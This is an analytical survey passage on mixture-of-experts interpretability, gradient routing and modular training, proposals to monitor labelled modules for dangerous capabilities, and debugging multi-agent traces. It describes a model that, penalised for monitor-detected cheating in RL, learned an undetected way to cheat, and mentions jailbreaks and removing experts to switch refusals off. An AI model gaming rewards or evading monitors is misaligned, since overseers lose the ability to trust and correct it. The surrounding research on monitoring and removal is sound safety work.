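Features in superposition can interfere with one another, but not within a given layer if the router sends them to different experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on toy models that compress a list of features, most of them zero in any given example, into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. One dense model compressed 20 features into 6 dimensions, and a comparable mixture-of-experts model had three experts with 2 dimensions each. They represented similar numbers of features, 10 and 8, but in the mixture-of-experts model a feature could interfere only with others in the same expert.

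In a larger experiment, with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense model packed the most features into each dimension, and models with 4, 10 and 20 experts packed in progressively fewer. Their routing sparsity hardly differed (0.25, 0.2 and 0.25), so the number of experts seems to have mattered more here than the fraction of them that were active. The dense model had the lowest reconstruction error throughout, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

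Chaudhari and colleagues are cautious about generalizing these results. Their models have no attention, often use only one expert at a time, and learn from synthetic features that occur independently. They also use "monosemantic" to mean less superposition. This is different from having one neuron per concept, because two features can be at right angles and still both be spread over the same pair of neurons.

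### Probing single neurons

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in six real language models with experts and six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts that a program can label automatically, such as whether a token is a verb, contains a digit, belongs to a loop in computer code or is part of a subscript in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of the concept.

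Their tool was the k-sparse probe. For each neuron j, it calculates

aⱼ = |average activation with the concept − average activation without it|

and keeps the k neurons with the largest values. A linear classifier then learns to predict the concept from those k neurons alone, using three-quarters of the tokens, and the remaining quarter provides its F1 score. Herbst and colleagues tried k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. A good score at k = 1 means that a single neuron carries most of the information.

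They probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the mixture-of-experts models, and reported the best result for each concept. The experts scored higher, most clearly at k = 1, where they often came close to a perfect score while the dense models did poorly. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total size but uses seven times as many parameters per token. Among the mixture-of-experts models, the sparser Qwen3-30B-A3B did noticeably better than Mixtral.

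Herbst and colleagues compared models of equal active size as well as this pair of roughly equal total size, so the result is less likely to be an effect of scale. However, a high score at k = 1 shows that a concept is concentrated in one neuron, but that neuron may also respond to other things. A neuron that detects digits and also fires on the names of rare minerals would score almost as high as one that detects only digits, because few of the negative examples would mention minerals.

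### How much the choice of expert could inflate the scores

The probes on experts had two advantages over those on dense layers. Each handled only tokens that the router had already sent to its expert, and the best probe could be chosen from a much larger set.

The second advantage matters because every test score contains some luck. Suppose N probes are equally good and their scores vary around the true value with standard deviation σ. For normally distributed errors, the chance that a given score is more than t too high is roughly e^(−t²/2σ²). About one of the N scores will therefore be that far off when N × e^(−t²/2σ²) = 1, which gives

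t = σ√(2 ln N)

The best score exceeds the true value by roughly this amount, or somewhat less when N is small. Routing also increases σ because each expert receives only some of the tokens. If OLMoE's router spread the 5,000 tokens evenly, each expert would receive 625, leaving about 156 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. The table applies the formula to four of the models, assuming every probe has a true accuracy of 80%, which gives σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / test tokens).

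| Model | Routing sparsity | Layers or experts to choose from | Test tokens for each | Possible inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | not applicable | 32 | 1,250 | 3 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 | 8 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 12 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 19 points |

These are rough upper estimates, because experts are not equally good at any one concept, which leaves fewer serious candidates, and accuracy is only a stand-in for F1. But their order is a problem for Herbst and colleagues, because luck alone would make experts look better than dense layers and sparser models look better still. It would also make the gap shrink at high k, since luck can raise scores less when every probe is nearly perfect.

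Filtering causes a separate problem, because the 5,000 tokens are balanced between positive and negative examples but those that reach a particular expert may not be. If a fraction p of them are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 when p is 0.5 and 0.95 when p is 0.9. An expert that receives mostly digits can therefore score highly for "contains a digit" without any informative neurons, and choosing the best expert for each concept favours such cases. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, and they deliberately measure what remains inside the expert. Even so, some of the score may be due to the router's filtering and not to the neurons.

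The paper's appendices describe no control for either problem in the probing experiment, though they describe a sample-size correction for a separate measure of specialisation. Both controls would be easy to add. Researchers could choose the expert on one set of tokens, report its score on another, and subtract the score of a classifier that always predicts "yes". They could also treat the dense models the same way by sorting their tokens into 64 groups with similar activations, probing each group and keeping the best. If the dense models then scored as well, the experts' advantage would come from sorting the tokens and not from cleaner neurons.

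I expect some of the gap to survive, since luck can hardly explain concepts on which dense models do badly and experts are nearly perfect. The trend with sparsity is weaker evidence. Besides the selection problem, it relies heavily on Mixtral, whose experts may be unusual for a reason other than sparsity. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) attributes their lack of specialisation to sparse upcycling, a training method in which the experts begin as copies of a dense model's layer.

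### Labelling whole experts

If the neurons in an expert are fairly clean and the router sends it only certain tokens, the expert might have a function that can be described in one sentence. Herbst and colleagues used a language model to write such descriptions for all the experts in 14 layers of three models. An expert can be selected and still have little effect, so they ranked text by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖, the size of the change the expert makes to the token's activations. From about 2 million tokens of text, cut into 32-token snippets, they took the 40 snippets with the highest values for each expert. The language model read 20 of these, along with the words the expert promoted most where its values peaked, and proposed a label. It then had to use the label to tell 10 of the remaining 20 snippets from 10 that belonged to other experts.

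Most labels scored above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The labels are also evidence in an old dispute about whether experts handle broad subjects such as biology or only particular words. Herbst and colleagues conclude that many experts perform fine-grained tasks. For example, expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. Another expert completes role-playing game jargon, turning "DR" into "Damage Reduction".

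To support this conclusion, they sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert's distribution over the clusters differed from the average for its layer, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. With 5,000 clusters, the bracket expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for the tokens it promoted. With only 10 clusters, the score for promoted tokens fell to 0.049. The expert therefore receives all kinds of text and promotes a narrow set of symbols, so its specialty looks much more like a task than a subject.

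A high score doesn't guarantee that a label is right, however. The label for one OLMoE expert, "proper names and locations from non-Western cultures", scored 0.88. But Herbst and colleagues found that the expert responds to fragments of words such as "iy", "az" and "aw", which are common in transliterated names. One of its top snippets was about a website called GuruFocus. An engineer who relied on the label might conclude that the model was processing someone's ethnicity when it was only processing spelling.

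Herbst and colleagues also ran what they call a causal check. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, they wrote 20 test sentences using only the expert's label. Every sentence had a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. They then ranked the experts in the layer by how much each contributed directly to the target word's score. In most cases, the expected expert came first or at least in the top eight.

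The top-eight result is weaker than it sounds, because only eight experts are active for each token, so any active expert with a positive contribution would qualify. The control is also weak, because the router left out the expert in question 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts, while a random choice of 8 of the 64 would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The more informative result is that the router consistently selected the expert on sentences written for it, so the labels predict something about new text. The researchers did not disable any experts in this check, so it shows what an expert adds to the prediction but not how the model would behave without it.

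### Whether an expert has one job

The labels probably leave out much of what the experts do. If use is roughly even, each OLMoE expert processes about an eighth of all tokens. Closing LaTeX brackets can't account for an eighth of ordinary text, so the expert with that label must be doing something else with the remaining tokens. A label based on the 40 most extreme snippets out of some 60,000 describes the expert only at that extreme, and the test uses snippets from the same 40.

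In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) repeated the labelling procedure with a harder test. For each expert, they used 15 passages in which the router had selected it and 85 in which it had not, and they told the scoring model to reject superficial matches. The labels scored only 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and 0.305 on OLMoE, where 19% of them scored zero. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26 on this test and 0.67 on the original. Lasy and colleagues note that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The tests also measure different things. The original covers the moments when an expert contributes most, while the new one covers all the times the router selects it, which matters more for reading a routing log.

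Lasy and colleagues propose that an expert specialises in a collection of unrelated narrow topics. One expert, for example, responded both to certain instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when each expert would be selected, and sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features would fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if they were assigned at random. The averages were 11.3 groups for a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for a late layer of OLMoE. The experts are therefore more coherent than a random collection, but much closer to random than to having a single subject.

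The theory of superposition that predicts cleaner neurons also predicts this mixture of topics. Herbs and computer code rarely occur together, so a network can save space by giving both to the same expert. The penalty for uneven use also encourages it, because when a training batch contains mostly medical text, the router has to spread medical tokens across all the experts to keep their use even. Herbst and colleagues could therefore be right about the neurons and still wrong about the experts, since an expert might have one easily read neuron for herbs and another for code but no sensible name as a whole.

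Defenders of task experts can reply that inputs on unrelated subjects may need the same operation. For example, physics and economics texts both contain brackets that need closing, so a list of the features that predict routing to a bracket-closing expert would show two subjects even though the expert has one task. Lasy and colleagues leave this possibility open. To settle it, researchers would have to disable an expert on text where its label doesn't apply. If the expert has only one job, the model's predictions on that text should barely change.

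Doubts about specialisation are not new. The developers of Mixtral reported in 2024 that they could see no obvious pattern linking experts to the topic of a text. Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't refer to topics at all. Because a router only multiplies activations by a matrix P, two tokens with similar activations must get similar scores:

‖Px₁ − Px₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Tokens with similar activations get similar scores, but tokens with quite different activations can too. Experts therefore appear to specialise whenever the model gives different kinds of text different activations, and the routing log is a lossy summary of those activations. On this account, understanding the log is at least as hard as understanding the activations.

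Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that the experts a model uses can differ greatly from what a reader would expect. They took solutions to 30 competition problems by 60 models and compared which experts processed most of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem by two different models shared about 60% of these experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same model. In another test, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts in its later layers to process a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed only as it wrote its answer. When the researchers removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, the model's prediction loss on prompts rose by less than 10%, which alone would suggest that the removed experts were nearly useless, but the loss on the text that followed rose substantially.

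Routing differs between broad kinds of text, such as mathematics and web pages. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which removing a small set of experts switched a model's safety refusals on or off. Such results show that an expert takes part in a behavior, but not that it does nothing else, so an engineer who removes an expert to stop one behavior should expect to damage others.

### Models built to have readable experts

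If experts mix topics because there are too few of them, adding more might help. Typical models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer. *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name with 262,144. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so the model builds each expert from two halves. 512 versions of each half give 512 × 512 possible pairs, and the number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

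The loss of accuracy is fairly small. Park and colleagues trained Monet and ordinary dense models on 100 billion tokens and compared them on eight benchmarks at three sizes, up to about 4 billion parameters. The better version of Monet averaged 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points below the dense model, and the other version 1.7 to 3.2 points. By contrast, when they replaced feed-forward outputs in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's average score dropped from 57.1% to 47.3%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because an observer can run one alongside a model without feeding its output back in.

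Even with so many experts, the labels need checking. Park and colleagues label one expert "Chemical Compounds", and its top examples include SO₂ and CCl₄, but also "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which appear to be names of products or recipes. The expert may be responding to capital letters followed by numbers. Each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts, so an engineer can't retrain one expert's weights without changing many others.

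Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, try to make the neurons readable instead. They point out that a layer of experts is mathematically the same as one very wide layer in which most neurons are switched off. Their earlier tests on small chess-playing models suggested that wide layers with few active neurons are easier to read. Their design, MoE-X, uses an activation function that sets many neurons to exactly zero. The MoE-X router estimates how many neurons each expert would activate and selects those that would activate the fewest.

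The chess tests are useful because the position on the board supplies the right answers. For each property of the board, such as whether a particular square holds a knight, Yang and colleagues found the neuron that predicted it best, then averaged those neurons' F1 scores. A model with very wide layers scored 0.53, while a narrower model plus a sparse autoencoder, with a similar number of parameters in total, scored 0.45. Part of this gain may come from wider layers having more neurons and so more chances to find a good predictor, as with the probes on experts.

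Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X performs about as well as dense models and predicts text better than GPT-2. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much performance a modern model would lose with this design. The design also makes the routing log less informative, because the router now selects experts for having few active neurons. Gao and colleagues, in their survey of built-in interpretability, warn more generally that routing complicates training and may limit what a model can express. Neither Monet nor MoE-X assigns any expert a subject in advance; doing so requires labelled training data.

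### Using routing records in an audit

A routing log can be useful even if nobody can say what the experts do, for example to explain why the router chose one expert over another. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) examines this in models that select two experts per token, using the margin between the second-ranked expert and the third, which the router doesn't use. The router reads a state that earlier layers update, so an auditor can calculate how much each update contributed to the margin. This traces the choice back to particular layers, but the auditor still needs to know what the two experts would have done differently.

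Another use is to detect harmful requests without reading them. *RouteScan* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts the processor threads that a graphics chip devotes to each expert while the model reads a prompt. The count rises in proportion to the number of tokens the expert receives. RouteScan converts the counts into shares for each layer, adds a few measures of how evenly the work is spread, and feeds the result to a linear classifier. An outside auditor would see only the thread counts, not the prompt, the reply or the model's activations.

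Lv and colleagues trained the classifier on several collections of harmful prompts and tested it on one it had not seen. AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, ranged from 0.919 to 0.999 across four models and two kinds of chip. The classifier also detected harmful requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The lowest AUROC on these was 0.954, though accuracy in that case was only 85%.

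These are strong results for such a crude signal, but the test was easier than real use. Lv and colleagues made the harmless prompts by replacing the dangerous words in harmful ones, so the classifier may have learned to detect vocabulary. Medical or security questions that use the same words for legitimate reasons would be harder to classify. Harmful prompts are also rare in practice. In the weakest result, accuracy was about 85%. If the classifier erred equally often on harmful and harmless prompts, and 1 prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1 in 180 flagged prompts would be harmful. RouteScan could still help an auditor decide where to look more closely, but its flags alone would not justify accusing a user.

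The privacy protection is only partial. When Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct medical prompts from the counts, they recovered no names, dates or other exact details, but a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an AUROC of 0.73. Logs that list the experts for every token are riskier than totals, and Wang and colleagues cite security research that treats expert selections as a way users' queries can leak.

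RouteScan also stops recording once the model has read the prompt. It therefore classifies the request but does not show whether the model refused or complied. Wang and colleagues found that routing during a prompt does not predict routing during the reply, so an auditor who wants to know what the model did would also have to record routing during the reply.

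## Training capabilities into named parts of a network

Engineers can name a part of a network before training, but if they train on the network's output alone, the capability they named it for may develop elsewhere, as it did in the neural module networks. Engineers who want a virology module therefore have to label some of the training text and use the labels to control which weights that text updates.

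DEMix, a 2021 design by Gururangan and colleagues, gives each subject its own expert in every feed-forward layer and sends each text only to the expert for its subject. Because the experts share no feed-forward weights, each must learn the basics of language from its own subject's text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues found in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) that this works poorly when some subjects have far less text than others. Newer methods pass all text through a large shared network and restrict which weights each text can change.

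### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by modifying backpropagation. For each value v inside the network, the training program calculates

g(v) = Σᵤ α(v,u) × g(u) × ∂u/∂v

where g(v) estimates how much a small change in v would alter the loss, and the sum covers every value u that v feeds into directly. In ordinary backpropagation, α is always 1. In gradient routing, the designer chooses α separately for each training example. Setting it to 0 blocks the signal, so the weights that produce v don't learn from that example. The blocked part of the network still runs and contributes to the output.

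Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and penalised large values. They then trained a new decoder on only the last 16 numbers. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation was not automatic, because a network trained on only half the digits, without routing, could also encode the other half with little error.

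Routing can also affect text that has no label. In a 303-million-parameter language model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single number in the activations of 13 layers. The words most closely aligned with that number came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption. Once labelled examples have created a useful feature in one place, the network also uses it for related text, so training does less to build the same feature in other weights.

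Absorption is important because labels are rarely complete. In a model with 28 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues tried to isolate the ability to predict children's stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons, routed selected words from the labelled stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the stories lacked labels, this removed more of the ability than training without the labelled stories did. DEMix did much worse. Unless every forest story had a label, removing its forest expert improved the model's predictions on forest stories, because the other expert had learned from the unlabelled ones and from far more text overall. However, gradient routing made the model worse at predicting other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed.

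The largest test used a model with 700 million parameters. The researchers routed 20 virology-related words and word fragments to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the whole model. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. The remaining increases were 0.18 for virology and 0.03 for web text. The removal was therefore selective only after the repair, and someone watching those neurons before the deletion would have been wrong to assume that they handled only virology.

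### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve one attention head and 64 feed-forward neurons in each layer for the subject they want to isolate. Text labelled with that subject passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text without a reliable label updates all the weights as usual. The earlier method blocked signals at the activations, which disturbed learning in other layers and still let routed text update some shared weights. SGTM calculates every gradient normally and then discards the unwanted weight updates.

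Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a capability remains outside the reserved weights. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, and isolated Spanish in the reserved weights. They deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. They define leakage as the ratio of these two amounts, 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.007. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish, leakage would have been 1, because the unlabelled text would have trained the model normally.

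Leakage in this model stayed below about 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. This is encouraging, but the models had only 8 to 64 million parameters, so the trend is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

A more realistic test used 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The subject was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues expressed the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means that, by their estimate, an ordinary model would need 38% less compute to reach the same loss.

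| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after removal | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Training without biology articles | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Training without biology or related articles | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The researchers intended the high penalty for biology, and the knowledge was hard to restore. Retraining the model to an ordinary level took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the model that had never read biology or related articles. When the researchers instead used a standard method to suppress biology in a finished model, restoring the knowledge took 13 million tokens.

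SGTM's penalty on other topics, which the paper gives as 5% in some places and 6% in others, was low, but the penalty on subjects close to biology was 38%. Filtering out biology articles improved performance on other topics, because the compute it saved went to more text about them. SGTM was therefore about 14% behind the filtered model on those topics (0.95/1.10 ≈ 0.86).

The more serious problem for an observer is that the model was poor at biology even before the removal. Its penalty was already 85%, so there was no competent biology module to watch. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more neurons and let biology text update some of the shared weights, the penalty before removal fell to 30%, but the penalty after removal also fell, from 99% to 88%. A module that works well may therefore have to share more of its knowledge with the rest of the network.

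### Modular pretraining

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), to give modules that are useful when present and removable when not. Each layer has a large core network that always runs and a small module for each special subject. For an input x, the layer computes

y = E₁(x) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(x)

where E₁ is the core, Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the shared weights only some of the time, with a probability of 0.3 in one experiment and 0.5 in another. General text always updates the shared weights. Sometimes a random module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

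The researchers report compute ratios, where 1 means that a model does as well as an ordinary one and 0.6 means that the ordinary model did as well after only 60% of its training. They first trained a model with 26 million parameters on short stories, with modules for four of the 48 topics. Topics averaged 0.95 with their modules on, and general performance was 0.94. With its module off, the topic "a deadline or time limit" scored 0.61. A separate model that had never read stories on that topic scored 0.65, so most of the remaining performance probably came from features that all the stories have in common.

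They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules off gave results close to those of separate models trained without the relevant text, and the method needed one training run instead of five. The modules added at most 10% to the active feed-forward parameters. When only half of the data had labels, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which again suggests absorption.

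GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues ran only one experiment at each of the two largest sizes, and they attribute an unusually good virology score at 5 billion to their training settings. Engineers who have complete labels may not need GRAM, because small adapters trained on top of a finished general model did about as well. Unlike GRAM's modules, though, the adapters usually interfered with one another when several ran at once.

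These results are about removal, and they don't make the networks much easier to observe. GRAM has no router, so its operator decides which modules are on, and a log of active modules would only repeat the operator's settings. SGTM's reserved weights run on every token. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a monitor could look for strong activity in a localised module, but that signal is useful only if the activity depends on what the model is doing.

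### Penalties on connections

Designers who have no labels can instead penalise the connections between neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) describes an early penalty that encouraged small networks to form clusters with little loss of accuracy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced the penalty on long connections that Soligo and colleagues later adapted. After giving every neuron a position, they trained the network to minimise

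prediction loss + λ × Σ (length of connection × size of weight)

with a similar term for biases. Training can get stuck with a few long connections, so the program also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer whenever this lowers the cost. They call the method brain-inspired modular training.

When one output depended only on the first and third inputs and another only on the second and fourth, the network split into two unconnected parts, each using the right inputs. The training method reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0% and raised the error on one mathematical formula about elevenfold, though that error was still small. Liu and colleagues tested only toy problems.

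Visibly separate parts of a network may all do the same job. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around at 59, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The network formed three separate parts, and disabling any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. The researchers concluded that the parts worked on the same problem and combined their answers in something like a vote. The layout also changed when they altered the starting weights by about a millionth, so engineers could not have named the parts in advance. Roland and colleagues cite a related study by Golechha and colleagues, in which penalising connections between clusters produced smaller circuits but no more specialisation by task.

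Soligo and colleagues added a way to find the modules automatically in their grid-world agents. They first group neurons that have strong connections, then group them again by how closely their activations rise and fall together. The program merges neighbouring groups for as long as this improves the agreement between the two groupings plus the groups' isolation, which is

isolation = weight inside the group / (weight inside + weight crossing its boundary)

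A group with 8 units of weight inside and 2 crossing its boundary has an isolation of 0.8. The researchers found the movement groups this way before disabling them. The penalty and swaps reduced performance and lengthened training by an average of 17%, but the final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters.

The same penalty revealed a fault in an agent that played the video game Pong. The sparse network had a strong connection to the input for the opponent's position. The agent had learned to rely on that input because the opponent always followed the ball, so it would have played badly against an opponent that moved differently. Soligo and colleagues retrained the agent without the input and saw only a minor drop in performance. The network had formed a single module, so sparsity rather than modularity made the fault visible.

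### A proposal to monitor labelled modules

In *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, Watts and Sokol (2026) propose a design, not yet tested, that combines labels with learned routing. They argue that developers need new signals to monitor because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Text first enters a general module, the "commander". A router then sends each token to a generalist module, to one or more specialist modules for subjects such as virology or cybersecurity, or to both. A final set of shared layers turns the result into output. The commander contains small labelled experts for abilities such as long-term planning and modelling deception.

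A monitor tracks which modules and experts the model uses for each token. Watts and Sokol consider the most worrying sign to be a dangerous subject combined with strategic reasoning, such as heavy use of both virology and deception experts. The system could then restrict the model's tools, alert staff or switch off the specialist module. They would combine forced routing during training with methods like SGTM and GRAM to keep each capability in its assigned part of the network. They would not use the monitor's readings to penalise the model during training.

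In 2024, Cloud and colleagues built a small labelled router for an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid towards either a diamond or a ghost. When the agent reached a labelled square, training updated only the expert for that kind of square, and the researchers trained the router to select the same expert. Using only the diamond expert then made the agent seek diamonds, even where it had no labels. With labels for 5% of squares, this method did about as well as others with six times as many labels. However, the grid is so simple that knowing which expert is active reveals almost everything about what the agent is trying to do.

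That would not be true of a virology module in a language model. If the module is active for 300 tokens, the model could be explaining how vaccines work, refusing a dangerous request or helping with one. The routing record contains one yes-or-no value per token for that module, but each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters. Naming the modules also doesn't create a point where the computation can be read, because they pass one another activations, so the opaque serial depth stays the same.

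Watts and Sokol acknowledge that the signal may be hard to read because a model might use its deception experts just to judge whether something it has read online is true. Removal tests don't address this. If a model is bad at virology without its virology module, an inactive module is good evidence that the model isn't doing advanced virology. But an active module is much weaker evidence that it is, because a module can run without contributing much. Researchers would have to record routing on harmless work to find out how often this happens.

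Watts and Sokol propose five experiments.

| Question | Test | Result that would support the design |
|---|---|---|
| Does routing show that a model is using a capability when it writes no reasoning? | Train a small modular model on artificial tasks and compare a routing monitor with one that reads only outputs | The routing monitor catches clearly more cases, with a tolerable number of false alarms |
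| Is the capability in its module? | Remove the specialist module and test the model again | The specialist skill gets worse and other skills survive |
| How much ability does the design cost? | Compare it with a standard mixture-of-experts model of similar cost | The gap is small, ideally under 10% |
| Does the separation survive reinforcement learning? | Fine-tune the model with a penalty for using the labelled expert | The skill gets worse instead of moving elsewhere |
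| Can engineers convert an existing model cheaply? | Train one new expert from a copy of part of a small open model, merge it back, and repeat the other experiments | The other four results still hold |

Only the first experiment tests the monitor itself, so it is probably the most important. With artificial tasks, researchers would know which capability each task needs, so they could count the monitor's mistakes. Success would show that routing reveals which capability the model is using, but not for what purpose. The second experiment resembles removal tests that GRAM has already passed, though without a learned router.

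### Objections to the proposal

Watts and Sokol first discuss the objection that if a capability leaks into the shared weights, the model may not need the labelled module. They reply that SGTM and GRAM have separated knowledge in small models, that extra training penalties could help, and that a model may still use the specialist module because it performs better. The low leakage in SGTM supports the first point. However, SGTM's biology module was weak, and GRAM deliberately lets some specialist text update the shared weights. Someone building a monitor would need both low leakage and a strong specialist module in the same model.

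Harmful abilities may also be combinations of harmless ones, such as general chemistry and planning. Watts and Sokol call this a real concern, especially for developers who rely on removing modules. For monitoring, they expect that using the specialist module would be easier for a model than becoming highly competent without it, but they have no experimental evidence for this. Roland and colleagues are more pessimistic about removal, and warn that capabilities that overlap substantially may be impossible to separate.

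Reinforcement learning could also erode the separation, since it rewards results regardless of which part of the network produced them. Watts and Sokol would keep restricting updates and checking for leakage throughout this stage. The best evidence so far comes from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They gave language models two small sets of new weights, one to keep and one to delete. An automatic monitor flagged some of the attempts in which a model cheated, and those attempts updated only the weights to be deleted.

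In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat in three ways, but a monitor could detect only one of them. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned another way to cheat and used it in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, the model cheated during training, but its total cheating rate was close to zero after the researchers deleted the part of the network trained to cheat. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, its success rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

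This shows that gradient routing can work during reinforcement learning. It does not show that modules formed in pretraining would survive reinforcement learning, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question. The mechanism is also uncertain. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled text mostly updated the reserved weights, as absorption predicts, but Ward and colleagues did not see a strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests. Ward and colleagues also warn that useful skills can end up in the weights marked for deletion, and that cheating can remain if the undetected kinds differ too much from the detected ones.

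Another difficulty is that experts often specialise in superficial features of text. Watts and Sokol would force specialisation in several ways, but leave routing freer in the first and last layers, where experts may need to handle syntax. They also accept that developers would probably have to build the design in from the start, which makes it harder to adopt.

They address the loss of capability by citing SGTM's penalty of about 6% and suggest that their design might achieve something similar. They add that running only some modules for each token would save compute. The 6% figure is accurate, but it covers only general knowledge in a 254-million-parameter model that was poor at biology even with its biology weights in place. GRAM provides better evidence of the penalty for training useful specialist modules, and its results are promising, but neither SGTM nor GRAM had to train a router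 to choose between modules.

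## Tracing a failure through the records of an agent system

The modules in these networks pass activations to one another, but agents in a team usually write to one another in ordinary language. If readable messages make a system easier to observe, they should help someone find the mistake after a failure by reading the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, messages and tool calls.

### Whether people find faults by reading messages

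Reading a trace is slow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs. Runs of one hand-designed team averaged only 33 steps, but each took an expert about 31 minutes. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers. Some took notes on long logs and rearranged them to reconstruct what the agents had planned. One developer often had to work out by hand whether the agents had followed their plan, because the logs did not record this.

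Sheng and colleagues then built a tool that uses a language model to arrange a log in three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the individual operations. They tested it with 12 developers on failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In 20 minutes, the developers found an average of 2.25 faults with plain logs and 3.67 with the layered summaries. Of the faults reported in a run, 20% were reported by all three people who examined it with plain logs, compared with 58% with the summaries. The researchers had no confirmed list of faults to check these reports against, so some of the faults may not have been real. People who read the same summary may also agree because it directs them to the same parts of the log.

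Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, asked participants to find two known bugs in the programs that run coding agents, with 12 minutes for each. People with raw logs succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts (17%). People with a debugger that summarises each step and displays the resulting changes to the code succeeded in 6 of 10. In one case, the agent's edits never reached the code, although the tool had returned a success message. This message was readable in the raw log but false, while the debugger made it easy to see that no file had changed. When participants only had to answer questions about what an agent had done, the two groups scored almost the same, at 64% and 67%.

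Both studies are small, but they suggest that people need more than readable messages to find faults reliably. The improvements came from organising the record and adding to it, which developers can also do for a single agent. All the agents that Hutter and Pradel studied work alone.

### What counts as finding the fault

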